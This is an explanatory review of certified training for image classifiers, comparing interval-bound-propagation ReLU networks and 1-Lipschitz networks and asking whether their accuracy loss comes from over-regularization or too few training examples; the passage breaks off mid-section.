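# Underfitting, over-regularization and sample complexity in certifiably trained networks

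## What is certified training, and what could explain the accuracy it costs?

An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute these scores through layers with millions of adjustable weights. They are accurate, but someone who shifts the pixels in a carefully chosen pattern, by amounts too small to see, can usually change the prediction. Pictures altered this way are called adversarial examples. Certified training is a family of methods that aim to produce networks for which a computer can prove, one picture at a time, that no small change to the pixels alters the prediction.

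Networks from certified training classify far fewer ordinary pictures correctly than networks trained in the usual way, and it is not obvious why. The method may restrict the network so heavily that it cannot even learn its training examples. Or the network may learn those well enough but need many more examples before its robustness carries over to new pictures. The remedy would be a gentler method in the first case and more data in the second, so it matters which explanation is right, and where.

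### Radius, accuracy and proof

The perturbation radius, written ε, is the largest change to an input that the guarantee must cover, measured in a stated norm. The max norm of a change is the largest shift in any single pixel value, and the Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. Pixel values come in levels from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A max-norm radius of 8/255 therefore allows every colour value of every pixel to shift by up to eight levels at the same time.

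Radii in different norms are not directly comparable. Most experiments on this question use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, each with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. A max-norm radius of 8/255 allows every value to shift by 8/255, which produces a Euclidean change of about 1.74. The usual Euclidean radius for the same images is 36/255, or 0.14, about twelve times smaller. But this smaller radius allows a single value to shift by 36/255, which the max-norm limit forbids. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so certified accuracies in the two norms should not be ranked against each other.

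Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified pictures that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which the network's answer has been proved correct under every perturbation within the radius. Both can be measured on training pictures or on test pictures, which the network never saw in training, and much of what follows depends on this distinction.

The proof comes from a verifier, a program that takes a network, a picture and a radius and tries to establish robustness. Given enough time, a complete verifier settles every case by returning either a proof or a perturbation that breaks the prediction. For the common kind of network this problem is NP-complete, as De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, and complete verifiers work through it by branch and bound, splitting it into cases and bounding each one. Because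 this can take too long, researchers set a time limit, commonly 1,000 seconds per picture, and count an unsettled picture as a failure. An incomplete verifier is much faster. It computes a lower bound on the correct class's lead over its rivals. A positive bound guarantees robustness, but a negative one is inconclusive because the true lead may still be positive.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robustness, since a network can be robust without being provably robust. The gap can be large after adversarial training, in which the network trains on perturbations found by an attack algorithm. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) trained a seven-layer network this way on CIFAR-10 for radius 8/255 in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training methods. Strong attacks failed on 35.93% of the test images, a respectable figure, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images.

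### Training on a bound

The first of the two families of certified networks consists of ReLU networks. These alternate linear layers, which compute weighted sums plus a constant, with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the correct class scores poorly against the others. Ideally, robust training would lower the worst loss anywhere within the radius, but computing that loss exactly is as hard as complete verification. Adversarial training instead uses the loss at the worst perturbation an attack could find, which underestimates the true worst loss. A bound-based loss comes from an upper bound on the worst loss, so a low value guarantees that the worst loss is also low.

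The standard bound is interval bound propagation (IBP), which *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) made practical for large networks. IBP computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer. If the inputs to a linear layer with weights W and constants b lie in intervals with centres μ and radii r, the outputs lie in intervals with centres Wμ + b and radii |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries. At a ReLU, IBP applies the function to both ends of the interval. The whole process takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

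Mao, Balauca and Vechev illustrate it with a network of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each free to move between −1 and 1, and the output

y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

The sum lies between −2 and 2, the ReLU turns that into 0 to 2, and so y lies between 0 and 2. Every one of these limits is exact. Now add a second hidden neuron, raise the constant a little, and let y stand for the correct class's lead over its only rival:

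y = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Each of the two sums has centre 0 and radius 2, so each ReLU gives an interval from 0 to 2, and the lower limit for y comes out at 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. IBP proves nothing here. But the lead never actually falls below 0.5. The first neuron reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1, the second only when x₂ = −1, and at either corner the other neuron is at zero. IBP keeps a separate interval for each neuron and so loses the fact that both depend on the same x₂. (In an example that Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, draw, the rival class trails by at least 0.3 everywhere, while the IBP limit has it ahead by 0.6.)

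With two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−y)). For the network above, it is 0.08 at the unperturbed input and 0.47 at the true worst point, but 1.70 when computed from the bound. A network that gave both classes equal scores would get 0.69, so training on the bound will push the weights away from the network above, even though that network is right everywhere in the box. Mao, Müller and colleagues quantify how far IBP is from exact by a ratio they call propagation tightness.

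Tighter bounds than IBP exist, but De Palma recounts that losses built on them have produced worse networks than IBP, the loosest bound, whose loss is smoother and easier to minimise. Researchers have instead mixed the IBP loss with other losses. Gowal and colleagues already combined it with the ordinary clean loss and gradually increased the radius from zero during training. Recent methods combine it with an adversarial loss, and MTL-IBP, one of the best known, uses a weighted sum of the two. These mixtures are no longer upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so a verifier has to provide the guarantee after training.

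### Robustness by construction

The second family builds the restriction into the network. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the output never changes by more than the input does. Designers ensure this by making every layer 1-Lipschitz, because if no layer increases the distance between two inputs, the whole network cannot either. Ordinary networks also have a limit on how much the output can change relative to the input, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, but its value is unknown. The simple estimate, which multiplies the limits of all the layers, is usually far too large to be useful.

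With a known Lipschitz limit, the certificate can be computed directly from the scores. Suppose the network is 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm and the correct class leads its nearest rival by a margin m. A perturbation of Euclidean size ε moves the vector of scores by at most ε. The lead shrinks most when the correct class's score falls by ε/√2 and the rival's rises by the same amount, which reduces the lead by √2·ε. If m is greater than √2·ε, the prediction cannot change. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) uses a radius of 36/255, at which the lead has to exceed 0.20. For networks that are 1-Lipschitz in the max norm, each score may move by the full ε, so the threshold is 2ε.

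This takes one run of the network and no separate verifier. The test is still incomplete because a picture is safer than its margin indicates when the scores change more slowly than the limit permits. The architecture also excludes every function that stretches distances, even those that would have been robust on the pictures that matter. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proved that standard Lipschitz networks cannot express certain functions needed for max-norm robustness, and proposed a different design, SortNet, in response.

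### The size of the loss

On CIFAR-10, Mao, Balauca and Vechev's seven-layer network reaches 91.27% clean test accuracy after standard training. The same architecture, trained with MTL-IBP for a max-norm radius of 8/255, reaches 54.28% clean and 35.41% certified accuracy. Later work has barely changed the certified-training figures. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports 53.69% clean and 35.84% certified accuracy, the best certified result for a ReLU network in its comparison. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports an automated search over training settings for several methods and concludes that progress at larger radii has stalled. The exception is SortNet, which Melis and colleagues list at 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy.

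Clean accuracy therefore falls by 37 points, and the MTL-IBP network classifies another 19% of the test pictures correctly but without certification. Almost none of those 19 points are due to the verifier. Attacks fail on 36.02% of the pictures, so the network can be robust but unproven on at most 0.6% of them. On the rest of the 19%, an attack has found a perturbation that changes the network's answer.

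At the same radius and with the same architecture, adversarial training keeps 78.71% clean accuracy and withstands attacks about as often as certified training (a stronger variant withstands them on 42.48% of inputs). Training for robustness at all therefore accounts for roughly a third of the lost clean accuracy, and training for robustness that a verifier can prove accounts for the other two thirds.

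### Two explanations and an identity

Prach and Lampert argue that accuracy and robustness are compatible on pictures like these, because human vision is accurate and changes this small do not disturb it. An accurate and robust classifier therefore exists, and the open question is why training fails to find it.

One possible explanation is over-regularization. Regularization is anything that restricts which networks training can produce, usually to stop the network from memorising its examples. A bound-based loss does this as a side effect, because it steers training away from networks like the toy one above, which are robust but have poor IBP bounds. If it excludes too many networks, those that remain cannot fit even the training data, which is underfitting. Mao, Müller and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to IBP's heavy regularization. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the over-regularization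 would come from the architecture.

The other possible explanation is sample complexity, the number of training examples needed to reach a given accuracy on new data. Prach and Lampert argue that training can find networks that fit the training pictures robustly, but that 50,000 pictures are too few to determine a rule that is also robust on new ones. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) gave an earlier hint of this when it found large gaps between training and test accuracy for adversarial training and related methods, though none of those networks had certificates.

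A piece of bookkeeping separates the two. Call the share of pictures without a certificate the certified error, and let the certified generalization gap be certified accuracy on training data minus certified accuracy on test data. Then

test certified error = training certified error + certified generalization gap.

This holds for any network because training accuracy appears twice on the right-hand side, with opposite signs, and cancels. For example, two hypothetical networks could both reach 60% certified accuracy on test data, which is a certified error of 40 points. If the first reaches 65% on its training data, its test error consists of 35 points of training error and a gap of 5. If the second reaches 95% on its training data, its test error consists of 5 points of training error and a gap of 35. A benchmark that lists only test results would show the same number for both, even though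 the first network has failed to learn its training examples and the second has learned almost all of them but generalizes poorly.

Whoever computes the sum has to use the same radius, verifier and time limit on both sets of pictures. The settings also should not be tuned on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues note that researchers in the field commonly do this, and got worse results almost every time they tuned on held-out training pictures instead. Published test accuracies are therefore somewhat too high, and gaps computed from them somewhat too small.

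### What each explanation predicts

Each explanation implies something about what an experimenter should see, if everything else stays fixed.

| Measurement or change | Over-regularization | Too few examples |
|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy on training data | Low, and close to the test figure | High, and far above the test figure |
| A weaker bound or penalty | Training and test accuracy both rise | Training accuracy rises, test accuracy stalls or falls |
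| More training data | Test accuracy hardly moves | Test accuracy rises and the gap closes |
| A larger model | Both rise if size was the restriction; little change if the loss was | Little change without more data |

Weakening the bound far enough turns a ReLU network into an adversarially trained one, which no verifier can handle in reasonable time. Certified accuracy then collapses on both training and test data under either explanation, so the second row is informative only before that collapse. Clean accuracy, which needs no verifier, helps in interpreting the results up to that point.

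The last row is the least decisive. Adding neurons gives a network more functions to choose from, but if the loss ruled out the good ones in the smaller network, it may rule them out in the larger one too, so a null result is compatible with both columns. Data and size are also not independent. Prach and Lampert find that capacity is not the bottleneck at present, but they expect larger models to help once the training set grows by a few orders of magnitude.

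Low training accuracy could also result from stopping training too early. Prach and Lampert trained their 1-Lipschitz networks for 3,000 passes through the data to make them fit CIFAR-10 robustly, whereas the CTBENCH runs at 8/255 last 240 passes.

Both explanations can also be true of one network, because people choose penalties to suit the data they have. Mao, Balauca and Vechev found that settings published in earlier work often led to strong overfitting, so they adjusted an L1 penalty, which grows with the total absolute size of the network's weights, until training and validation accuracy roughly matched. The resulting networks would have a small gap between the two accuracies, as predicted in the left-hand column, but the reason for it would be a shortage of data.

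Their own test of the penalty suggests that the balance shifts with the radius. For plain IBP training at radius 2/255, a small penalty raised certified test accuracy from 55.45% to 55.99%, and a penalty five times as strong lowered it to 54.11%. At 8/255, even the small penalty lowered certified accuracy, from 35.28% to 34.36%. Kaulen and colleagues saw standard deviations of up to half a point between repeated runs, so the gain at 2/255 could be due to chance. The loss at 8/255 is harder to attribute to chance. One would expect such a loss if the IBP loss function at that radius already restricts the network more than the limited data requires.

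This also complicates the row on data. More training images reduce the risk of overfitting, so a sensible experimenter will relax the penalty. Training accuracy may then rise as the data grow, whereas with a fixed penalty it would stay level or fall.

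## How does a bound-based loss restrict what a network can learn?

A pixel affects a network's output along many paths, and some of these effects cancel because the pixel raises the output along one path and lowers it along another. IBP adds up the sizes of the effects and ignores their signs, so a network with many cancellations gets wide intervals and a high bound-based loss, even if its output hardly changes. Training on that loss removes the cancellations, which may prevent the network from learning some useful functions.

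### Lost cancellations

The earlier toy network with two ReLUs got a loose bound because IBP treated two uses of the same input as unrelated. The effect is easier to measure without ReLUs. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂

h₂ = x₁ − x₂

y = h₁ + h₂

Multiplying out gives y = 2x₁. If each input can move by up to ε, y can move by up to 2ε. IBP gives each hidden neuron a radius of 2ε and adds the two to get 4ε. Half of that comes from x₂, which has no effect on y.

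If the weights on x₂ are t and −t instead of 1 and −1, for some t between 0 and 1, the output is still 2x₁, so neither the clean loss nor the true worst-case loss depends on t. But the IBP radius is now 2(1 + t)ε, so gradient descent on the IBP loss will shrink t towards zero, where IBP becomes exact.

Shrinking t does no harm in this network, but it can when other outputs depend on the same hidden neurons. Suppose we add a second output, z = h₁ − h₂, which equals 2t·x₂. Shrinking t now shrinks z towards zero. The network can keep both outputs only if training reorganises it, for example so that h₁ carries x₁ and h₂ carries x₂. That is easy with two inputs and two hidden neurons, but much harder when a few hundred neurons have to handle thousands of inputs.

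The error also compounds with depth. With t = 1, the two layers above turn (x₁, x₂) into (2x₁, 2x₂). Repeating this pair of layers once gives a true radius of 4ε, while IBP gives 16ε. After ten layers, the true radius is 32ε and IBP gives 1,024ε.

### Propagation tightness

Mao, Müller and colleagues turn this into a measurement. For a linear network with weight matrices W₁ to W_L, they prove that the two radii are

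true radius = |W_L ⋯ W₁| ε

IBP radius = |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| ε

where the bars again mean entry-by-entry absolute values, and ε is a vector holding the radius of each input. In the upper formula the matrices are multiplied before the signs disappear, so opposite effects can cancel. In the lower one the signs are gone from the start. Propagation tightness, written τ, is the true radius divided by the IBP radius, computed separately for each output. It is 0.5 for the two-layer network above and 1/32 for the ten-layer one.

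If all the weights in the two-layer network are positive, so that h₂ is also x₁ + x₂, nothing cancels. Both radii are then 4ε and the tightness is 1. But the network now computes 2x₁ + 2x₂, which is a different function.

High tightness does not make a network robust. In the two-layer network, doubling every weight quadruples both radii and leaves τ unchanged. A network with a tightness of 1 can still change its prediction under a very small perturbation, and the IBP bounds will accurately reflect this. A network can also be robust with a tightness near zero, even when IBP cannot prove it.

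Untrained networks start out with very low tightness. For a two-layer linear network with d hidden neurons and independent Gaussian weights, the ratio of the expected radii is

τ(d) = √π · Γ((d+1)/2) / (d · Γ(d/2)) ≈ √(π/2d)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The approximation is easy to understand. The total effect of an input on an output is a sum of d random terms. With their signs, most of them cancel and the sum grows like √d, but IBP adds their absolute values, which grow like d. At d = 500, roughly the width of the last hidden layer in the usual seven-layer network, τ is 0.056, so the IBP interval is about 18 times too wide.

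Tightness decreases exponentially with depth. For an L-layer linear network, it is at most τ(d)^⌊L/2⌋, where d is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. With six layers and 500 neurons in each hidden layer, that is less than 0.0002. These formulas do not depend on the scale of the weights, so starting from smaller weights does not improve tightness.

### When is IBP exact?

In a two-layer linear network, each path from an input to an output runs through one hidden neuron, and its effect is the product of the two weights along it. Mao, Müller and colleagues show that IBP is exact for such a network on every input box if and only if no two paths between the same input and output have effects of opposite sign. Non-negative weights satisfy this condition and are not required, but the condition is nearly as strict as requiring them.

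A hidden neuron with nonzero connections to two pixels, A and B, and two classes, cat and dog, has four paths through it. The product of the four paths' effects contains each of the neuron's four weights twice, so it is a square and therefore positive. Under the exactness condition, every path has the same sign as the pixel's total effect on the class, so the product of the four total effects must also be positive, and any three of their signs determine the fourth. For example, if a brighter A raises the scores for both cat and dog, and a brighter B raises the score for cat, then a brighter B must also raise the score for dog.

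When all the weights and total effects are nonzero, this leaves only 2d − 1 of the d² signs free in a network with d inputs and d outputs, or 19 of 100 when d = 10. With ten classes and 3,072 pixel values, once the signs for one class are fixed, each of the other nine classes must use either the same sign as the first class for every pixel or the opposite sign for every pixel. A linear classifier of this kind therefore has at most two patterns of signs to tell ten classes apart. With more layers, more paths have to agree, so the conditions get stricter.

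A network can avoid this restriction by setting some weights to zero, because the counting argument assumes that none are. The outputs x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ have a forbidden pattern of signs, but IBP computes exact bounds for them if one hidden neuron computes x₁ and another computes x₂. The proof only rules out a hidden neuron that connects both inputs to both outputs. A network can therefore regain expressive power by giving each neuron fewer connections, but it then needs more neurons.

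These conditions describe the end point, τ = 1. The theorem about whether IBP training moves a network towards that point is weaker. If R(ε) is the average IBP loss at radius ε, then R(0) is the clean loss and R(ε) − R(0) is the loss added by the box. Mao, Müller and colleagues prove for linear networks that a small gradient step which lowers this added loss does not lower the tightness. The proof requires the same tightness for every pair of input and output. It also requires that changes to the weights have a much smaller relative effect on the true widths than on the IBP widths. If the network truly doubles the radius of a box, for instance, one ninth of the relative effect is small enough. A real network is unlikely to meet both requirements, and training on the clean loss may lower the tightness. The theorem makes it plausible that IBP training moves networks towards τ = 1, but the evidence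 that this happens in practice comes from measurements.

### From linear networks to ReLU networks

The theory of linear networks is useful for ReLU networks because a ReLU network is linear in a small enough neighbourhood of almost any input. In that neighbourhood, each neuron is either active and passes its value on, or inactive and outputs zero. Mao, Müller and colleagues delete the inactive neurons and compute the tightness of the linear network that remains. The sign conditions then apply only to the neurons that are active for a given image, and these can differ between images. This should make the restriction milder than in a linear network, although the theorems don't establish how much milder.

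At a realistic radius some neurons switch on or off inside the box, so the local tightness is an approximation. It was checked against the exact tightness of a three-layer network, computed by mixed-integer programming, which is slow but gives the true output range. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the local value was off by at most 0.5% for radii up to 0.05 and by 2.2% at 0.1. On CIFAR-10 the error stayed below 0.3% after adversarial training, but after IBP training the local value was about 1.2% too high.

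The deeper, seven-layer networks of Mao, Balauca and Vechev also have few switching neurons. At radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10, these make up between 0.97% and 1.26% of neurons after IBP training, and between 1.53% and 3.42% after MTL-IBP training.

The result on initial width also holds for two-layer ReLU networks, except that tightness is higher by a factor of √2 when the network is wide. This is because about half of the neurons are inactive at initialization, which has the same effect as halving the width. Random sampling gave factors of 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one, compared with the predicted 1.414. The evidence for the effect of training on ReLU networks is experimental.

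Mao, Müller and colleagues trained a four-layer network on CIFAR-10 with several methods. PGD is standard adversarial training. COLT aims for certifiable networks without IBP bounds, and IBP-R adds a weak IBP penalty to adversarial training. SABR runs an attack, then propagates only a small box around the perturbation it finds.

| Training method | Tightness at 2/255 | Tightness at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
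| PGD | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| COLT | 0.009 | 0.057 |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 0.124 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 0.950 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 0.977 |

After IBP training at 8/255, the IBP intervals are only about 2% wider than the true ones. After adversarial training they are more than 100 times too wide. (Clean accuracy falls from each row to the next at both radii, but the methods differ in more than their tightness, so the order alone does not establish a cause.)

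IBP's own certification rates show the same pattern. Mao, Balauca and Vechev tested their networks for radius 2/255 with both IBP and a complete verifier. IBP alone certified 54.22% of the CIFAR-10 test images for the IBP-trained network, and the complete verifier raised this only to 55.99%. For the MTL-IBP network, the figures were 0.62% and 64.41%. The MTL-IBP network is therefore provably robust on more images, even though it violates the exactness conditions so badly that IBP alone certifies almost no images. This shows that certified accuracy does not require the full restriction, at least for a small radius and a strong verifier.

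### Box size

How much training restricts a network depends mainly on the size of the box it propagates, and less on the radius ε that the certificate must cover. The two are the same in IBP training, but SABR propagates a box of radius λε, where the experimenter chooses the fraction λ. Mao, Müller and colleagues trained three-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with three values of λ and a range of ε, and found that tightness followed λε much more closely than ε. The same held on MNIST except at radii above 0.2. As the radius grew towards 0.05, tightness rose to about 0.98 with both IBP and SABR, but barely changed with adversarial training.

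The best training settings help explain why the restriction grows so quickly between the two usual radii. In the best settings that Mao, Balauca and Vechev found for CIFAR-10, SABR propagated a box of radius 0.3/255 for a target of 2/255 and 5.6/255 for a target of 8/255, so the box grew almost nineteenfold while the target grew fourfold. With MTL-IBP, the weight on the IBP loss rose from 0.01 to 0.5. Experimenters choose these settings for certified accuracy, so a network for 8/255 appears to need much more IBP regularization to remain certifiable.

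### Width and depth

If IBP training has to undo the looseness of a random network, adding layers should make training harder than adding neurons per layer, since initial tightness falls exponentially with depth but only like 1/√d with width. Mao, Müller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 by measuring certified training accuracy, the share of training images that IBP could certify. In networks with 3 to 13 layers, it rose only up to seven layers and then fell, even though added depth normally gives a network more capacity to fit its training data. The tightness of the trained networks fell quickly up to seven layers and then rose.

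They read this as stronger regularization in the deeper networks. Deep networks may instead be harder to train with IBP. Shi, Wang and colleagues showed in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* that intervals explode at the start of training under the usual weight initializations. With Xavier initialization, the average width grows by a factor of √n/4 at a layer whose neurons have n inputs each, which is about 45 for n = 32,768. Their proposed fix is to use smaller initial weights that hold the average width constant from layer to layer. The depth experiment used this initialization, so exploding intervals probably don't fully explain the result, but other optimisation problems could still contribute.

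As predicted, widening the seven-layer network from half to sixteen times its standard width raised certified training accuracy at every step, with diminishing returns, while tightness slowly declined. The gains on test data were small. At 2/255, doubling the width raised certified accuracy from 55.85% to 56.18% for IBP, from 62.84% to 63.28% for SABR and from 60.87% to 62.03% for IBP-R. At 8/255, SABR rose from 34.12% to 34.95%, but plain IBP fell from 34.17% to 33.98%, although the paper describes an improvement in all settings. Several of these differences are no larger than the half-point standard deviations that Kaulen and colleagues saw between repeated runs.

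Widening has a much larger effect on a network that starts out narrow. In a fully connected network with six hidden layers, trained with IBP on MNIST at radius 0.1, going from 100 to 400 neurons per layer raised certified test accuracy from 67.71% to 79.89% and lowered tightness from 0.871 to 0.803.

Another theorem suggests why narrow layers are so harmful. Suppose the images occupy only k dimensions of a much larger pixel space, as natural images roughly do. A linear layer with k neurons can then compress them, and the next layer can restore them perfectly. But if the k dimensions point in random directions, the restored box is wider than the original by a factor of about 0.64k under IBP, and about 0.8√k even with the tightest possible box at the end. For k = 100, these factors are 64 and 8. A layer as wide as the input can copy every pixel, and then the box does not grow. A layer wide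 enough for ordinary training may therefore be far too narrow for IBP training.

### Inactive neurons

Training can also narrow an interval by switching neurons off. If the interval entering a ReLU lies entirely below zero, the output is 0 and has no width, whereas an active neuron passes on the full width of its interval. Shi and colleagues found that IBP training therefore pushes neurons to be inactive. A neuron that is inactive for a picture contributes nothing to that picture's scores, and no gradient flows through it, so training on that picture cannot help reactivate it.

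In a seven-layer network trained for a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 without batch normalization, about 91% of neurons were inactive throughout the box and only 7% were active throughout it. Batch normalization rescales each neuron's inputs to a standard mean and variance, which shifts the intervals back towards zero. With it, 76% of neurons were inactive throughout the box and 21% were active throughout it. Shi and colleagues also added a penalty, applied while the radius is still growing, that keeps the contributions of active and inactive neurons in balance.

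Their ablation gives a rough idea of how much inactive neurons raise the error. With all the other improvements in place, the balancing penalty reduced the clean test error from 53.08% to 51.72% and the certified test error from 66.74% to 65.58%, averaged over five runs. Without batch normalization or any of the other changes, the clean error was 57.08% and the certified error was 69.43%. Not all of that difference can be attributed to inactive neurons, because batch normalization also helps ordinary training and another of the changes narrows the intervals directly.

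More accurate methods do not always keep more neurons active. Mao, Balauca and Vechev tested this by measuring model utilization, the share of neurons that are active on the unmodified image. Standard training, which does not train for robustness, still leaves more than half the neurons inactive, with utilization of 42.99% on MNIST and 35.79% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST at radius 0.1, MTL-IBP and TAPS (which uses IBP for the early layers and an attack for the rest) deactivated more neurons than IBP did, but had better clean accuracy, at 99.18% and 99.16% against 98.87%, and slightly better certified accuracy.

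At radius 0.3 on MNIST, those two methods kept more neurons active, but IBP did not. On CIFAR-10, none of the certified methods could activate more neurons at the larger radius, although adversarial training could. A plausible explanation is that inactive neurons do no harm on an easy task, where the network has capacity to spare, but begin to matter when the task is hard and the radius is large. However, both methods count active neurons one image at a time, so a low average does not distinguish dead neurons from those that respond only to the few images relevant to them.

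### What can an IBP-certified network express?

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that accurate networks can have good IBP bounds. For every continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose IBP interval on every box in the region matches the true range of f on that box to within δ at both ends. So for any accurate, robust network, there is another that is about as accurate and that IBP can certify almost as well as a complete verifier can certify the original.

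The proof builds the network explicitly. It cuts f into thin horizontal slices and approximates each slice with a sum of local bumps, which are small networks that output 1 on a grid cell and drop to 0 just outside it. Clipping each sum to the range from 0 to 1 limits the interval error to the height of the slice, and only a few slices can contribute any error. The number of bumps is a problem, because splitting each of 3,072 pixel values into just two ranges gives 2³⁰⁷² cells. Baader and colleagues offer no training method and leave open how large such a network has to be.

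They also show that IBP error depends on a network's weights, not just on the function it computes. In their example, two networks exactly compute a function that equals 1 for x below 0, falls linearly to 0 at x = 1, and stays at 0. For inputs between 0 and 1, IBP gives the correct range of 0 to 1 for one network and a range of 0 to 1.5 for the other. In principle, one could therefore convert any good network into a form that suits IBP. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the existence theorem to many activation functions besides ReLU, but also proves that the conversion is NP-hard in general.

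In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) place points on a line at a distance of 2 from each other and give them alternating labels. With three such points, no ReLU network of any shape allows IBP to certify every box around each point up to where the regions of neighbouring points meet. For networks with one hidden layer, a limit remains even when there is space between the regions. If the certificate only has to reach a distance α ≤ 1 from each point, IBP cannot certify any such network on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is 9 points for α = 0.5 and 25 for α = 0.1. Yet a network with one hidden layer can always classify the points with complete robustness if IBP does not have to certify it.

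Mirman and colleagues present the three-point theorem as an explanation for the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy, which seems too strong. The theorem applies only when the regions touch. If there is any space between them, the theorem of Baader and colleagues applies, and some deeper network can be certified. The results do show that IBP rules out networks that are perfectly robust, and that the networks it permits may have to be deeper or larger.

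Even if a suitable network exists, gradient descent may not find it. In *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) studied IBP training of a two-layer ReLU network with two classes, training only the hidden layer. They proved that training reaches zero robust error on the training data, with high probability, if the network is wide enough and the radius small enough. Convergence proofs for standard training require only sufficient width, but this proof fails above a certain radius however wide the network is. Wang and colleagues take this as a possible limitation of IBP training.

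The permitted radius is tiny because it shrinks at least as fast as 1/(d^2.5 · n³), where d is the number of inputs and n the number of training examples. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, that denominator is about 6.5 × 10²². The theorem therefore gives no assurance at 8/255, but it does not prove that training fails there either. The mathematics and the tightness measurements establish that IBP training restricts a network, but not that this restriction causes its loss of accuracy. The first evidence to examine on that question is how well these networks fit their training images.

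## Do certifiably trained networks fit their training data?

Some certifiably trained networks do fit their training data. Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks that fit CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, with certificates, at the usual Euclidean radius. But at a max-norm radius of 8/255, figures in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) imply that SortNet misclassifies between 31% and 42% of its unperturbed training images. For ReLU networks trained with a bound-based loss, no table of training-set results has been found at either of the usual radii.

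The figures below are all for CIFAR-10. A dash means that the figure does not apply or that none has turned up.

| Network | Norm and radius | Clean, training | Clean, test | Certified, training | Certified, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | none | 100% | 94% | – | – |
| 1-Lipschitz, with augmentation | Euclidean, 36/255 | – | – | 93% | 62% |
| 1-Lipschitz, no augmentation | Euclidean, 36/255 | – | – | almost 100% | much lower |
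| 1-Lipschitz, fully connected, no augmentation | Euclidean, 1 | – | – | almost 100% | much lower |
| SortNet with dropout | max norm, 8/255 | 57.5% | 53.4% | at most 57.5% | 39.7% |
| SortNet without dropout | max norm, 8/255 | 69.0% | 56.1% | at most 69.0% | 37.4% |
| ReLU, IBP | max norm, 2/255 | – | 67.5% | – | 56.0% |
| ReLU, MTL-IBP | max norm, 2/255 | – | 78.8% | – | 64.4% |
| ReLU, IBP | max norm, 8/255 | – | 48.5% | – | 35.3% |
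| ReLU, MTL-IBP | max norm, 8/255 | – | 54.3% | – | 35.4% |

### 1-Lipschitz networks at a small radius

The 93% and 62% come from a convolutional network that Prach and Lampert trained with augmentation (random crops, flips and blanked-out patches in the training pictures on every pass). At this radius, its certified test error of 38 points consists of 7 points of training error and a gap of 31 points between training and test error. The gap therefore makes up about four fifths of the certified error, as one would expect if the network had too few examples. An ordinary network trained on the same pictures has a clean gap of only 6 points.

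The remaining 7 points could still reflect a lack of capacity. To test this, Prach and Lampert turned augmentation off, trained for 3,000 passes and increased the offset in their loss. The loss subtracts this offset from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy, so an image whose correct class leads by exactly the offset counts as a tie. The offset is usually 0.25, slightly more than the lead of 0.20 required for a certificate at radius 36/255. They raised it to √2, the lead required at radius 1.

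Both networks, a convolutional one and an eight-layer fully connected one, then fitted the training set robustly. The fully connected network had almost perfect certified training accuracy even at radius 1, about seven times the usual radius. Test accuracy was much worse at every radius.

This experiment changed both the loss and the augmentation, but a second one changed only the augmentation. Prach and Lampert reduced every picture to its first 16 principal components, the 16 directions in which the dataset varies most, which account for 72% of the variance. A 1-Lipschitz convolutional network certified 64% of these simplified training pictures with augmentation (and 31% of the test pictures), compared with 97% of the training pictures without it. The architecture was the same both times, so a limit on what the network could represent does not explain the lower training figure. Augmentation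 makes the task harder because the network has to fit many versions of each picture.

Even if a 1-Lipschitz network can memorise its training data, the architecture might make it bad at learning rules that carry over to new pictures. These networks lack several components of ordinary ones, such as batch normalization and max pooling. Prach and Lampert therefore built one 1-Lipschitz architecture and trained it with different settings of a single loss,

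loss = CrossEntropy(Softmax(s / (std(s) + t) − y), y)

where s is the vector of scores, std(s) is its standard deviation, y is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and t is a number that the experimenter chooses. With t = 0, dividing all the scores by 100 leaves the loss unchanged, so training has no reason to produce the large leads that certificates require. With t = 0.1, scores that differ by much less than 0.1 get a high loss, and training has to spread them out.

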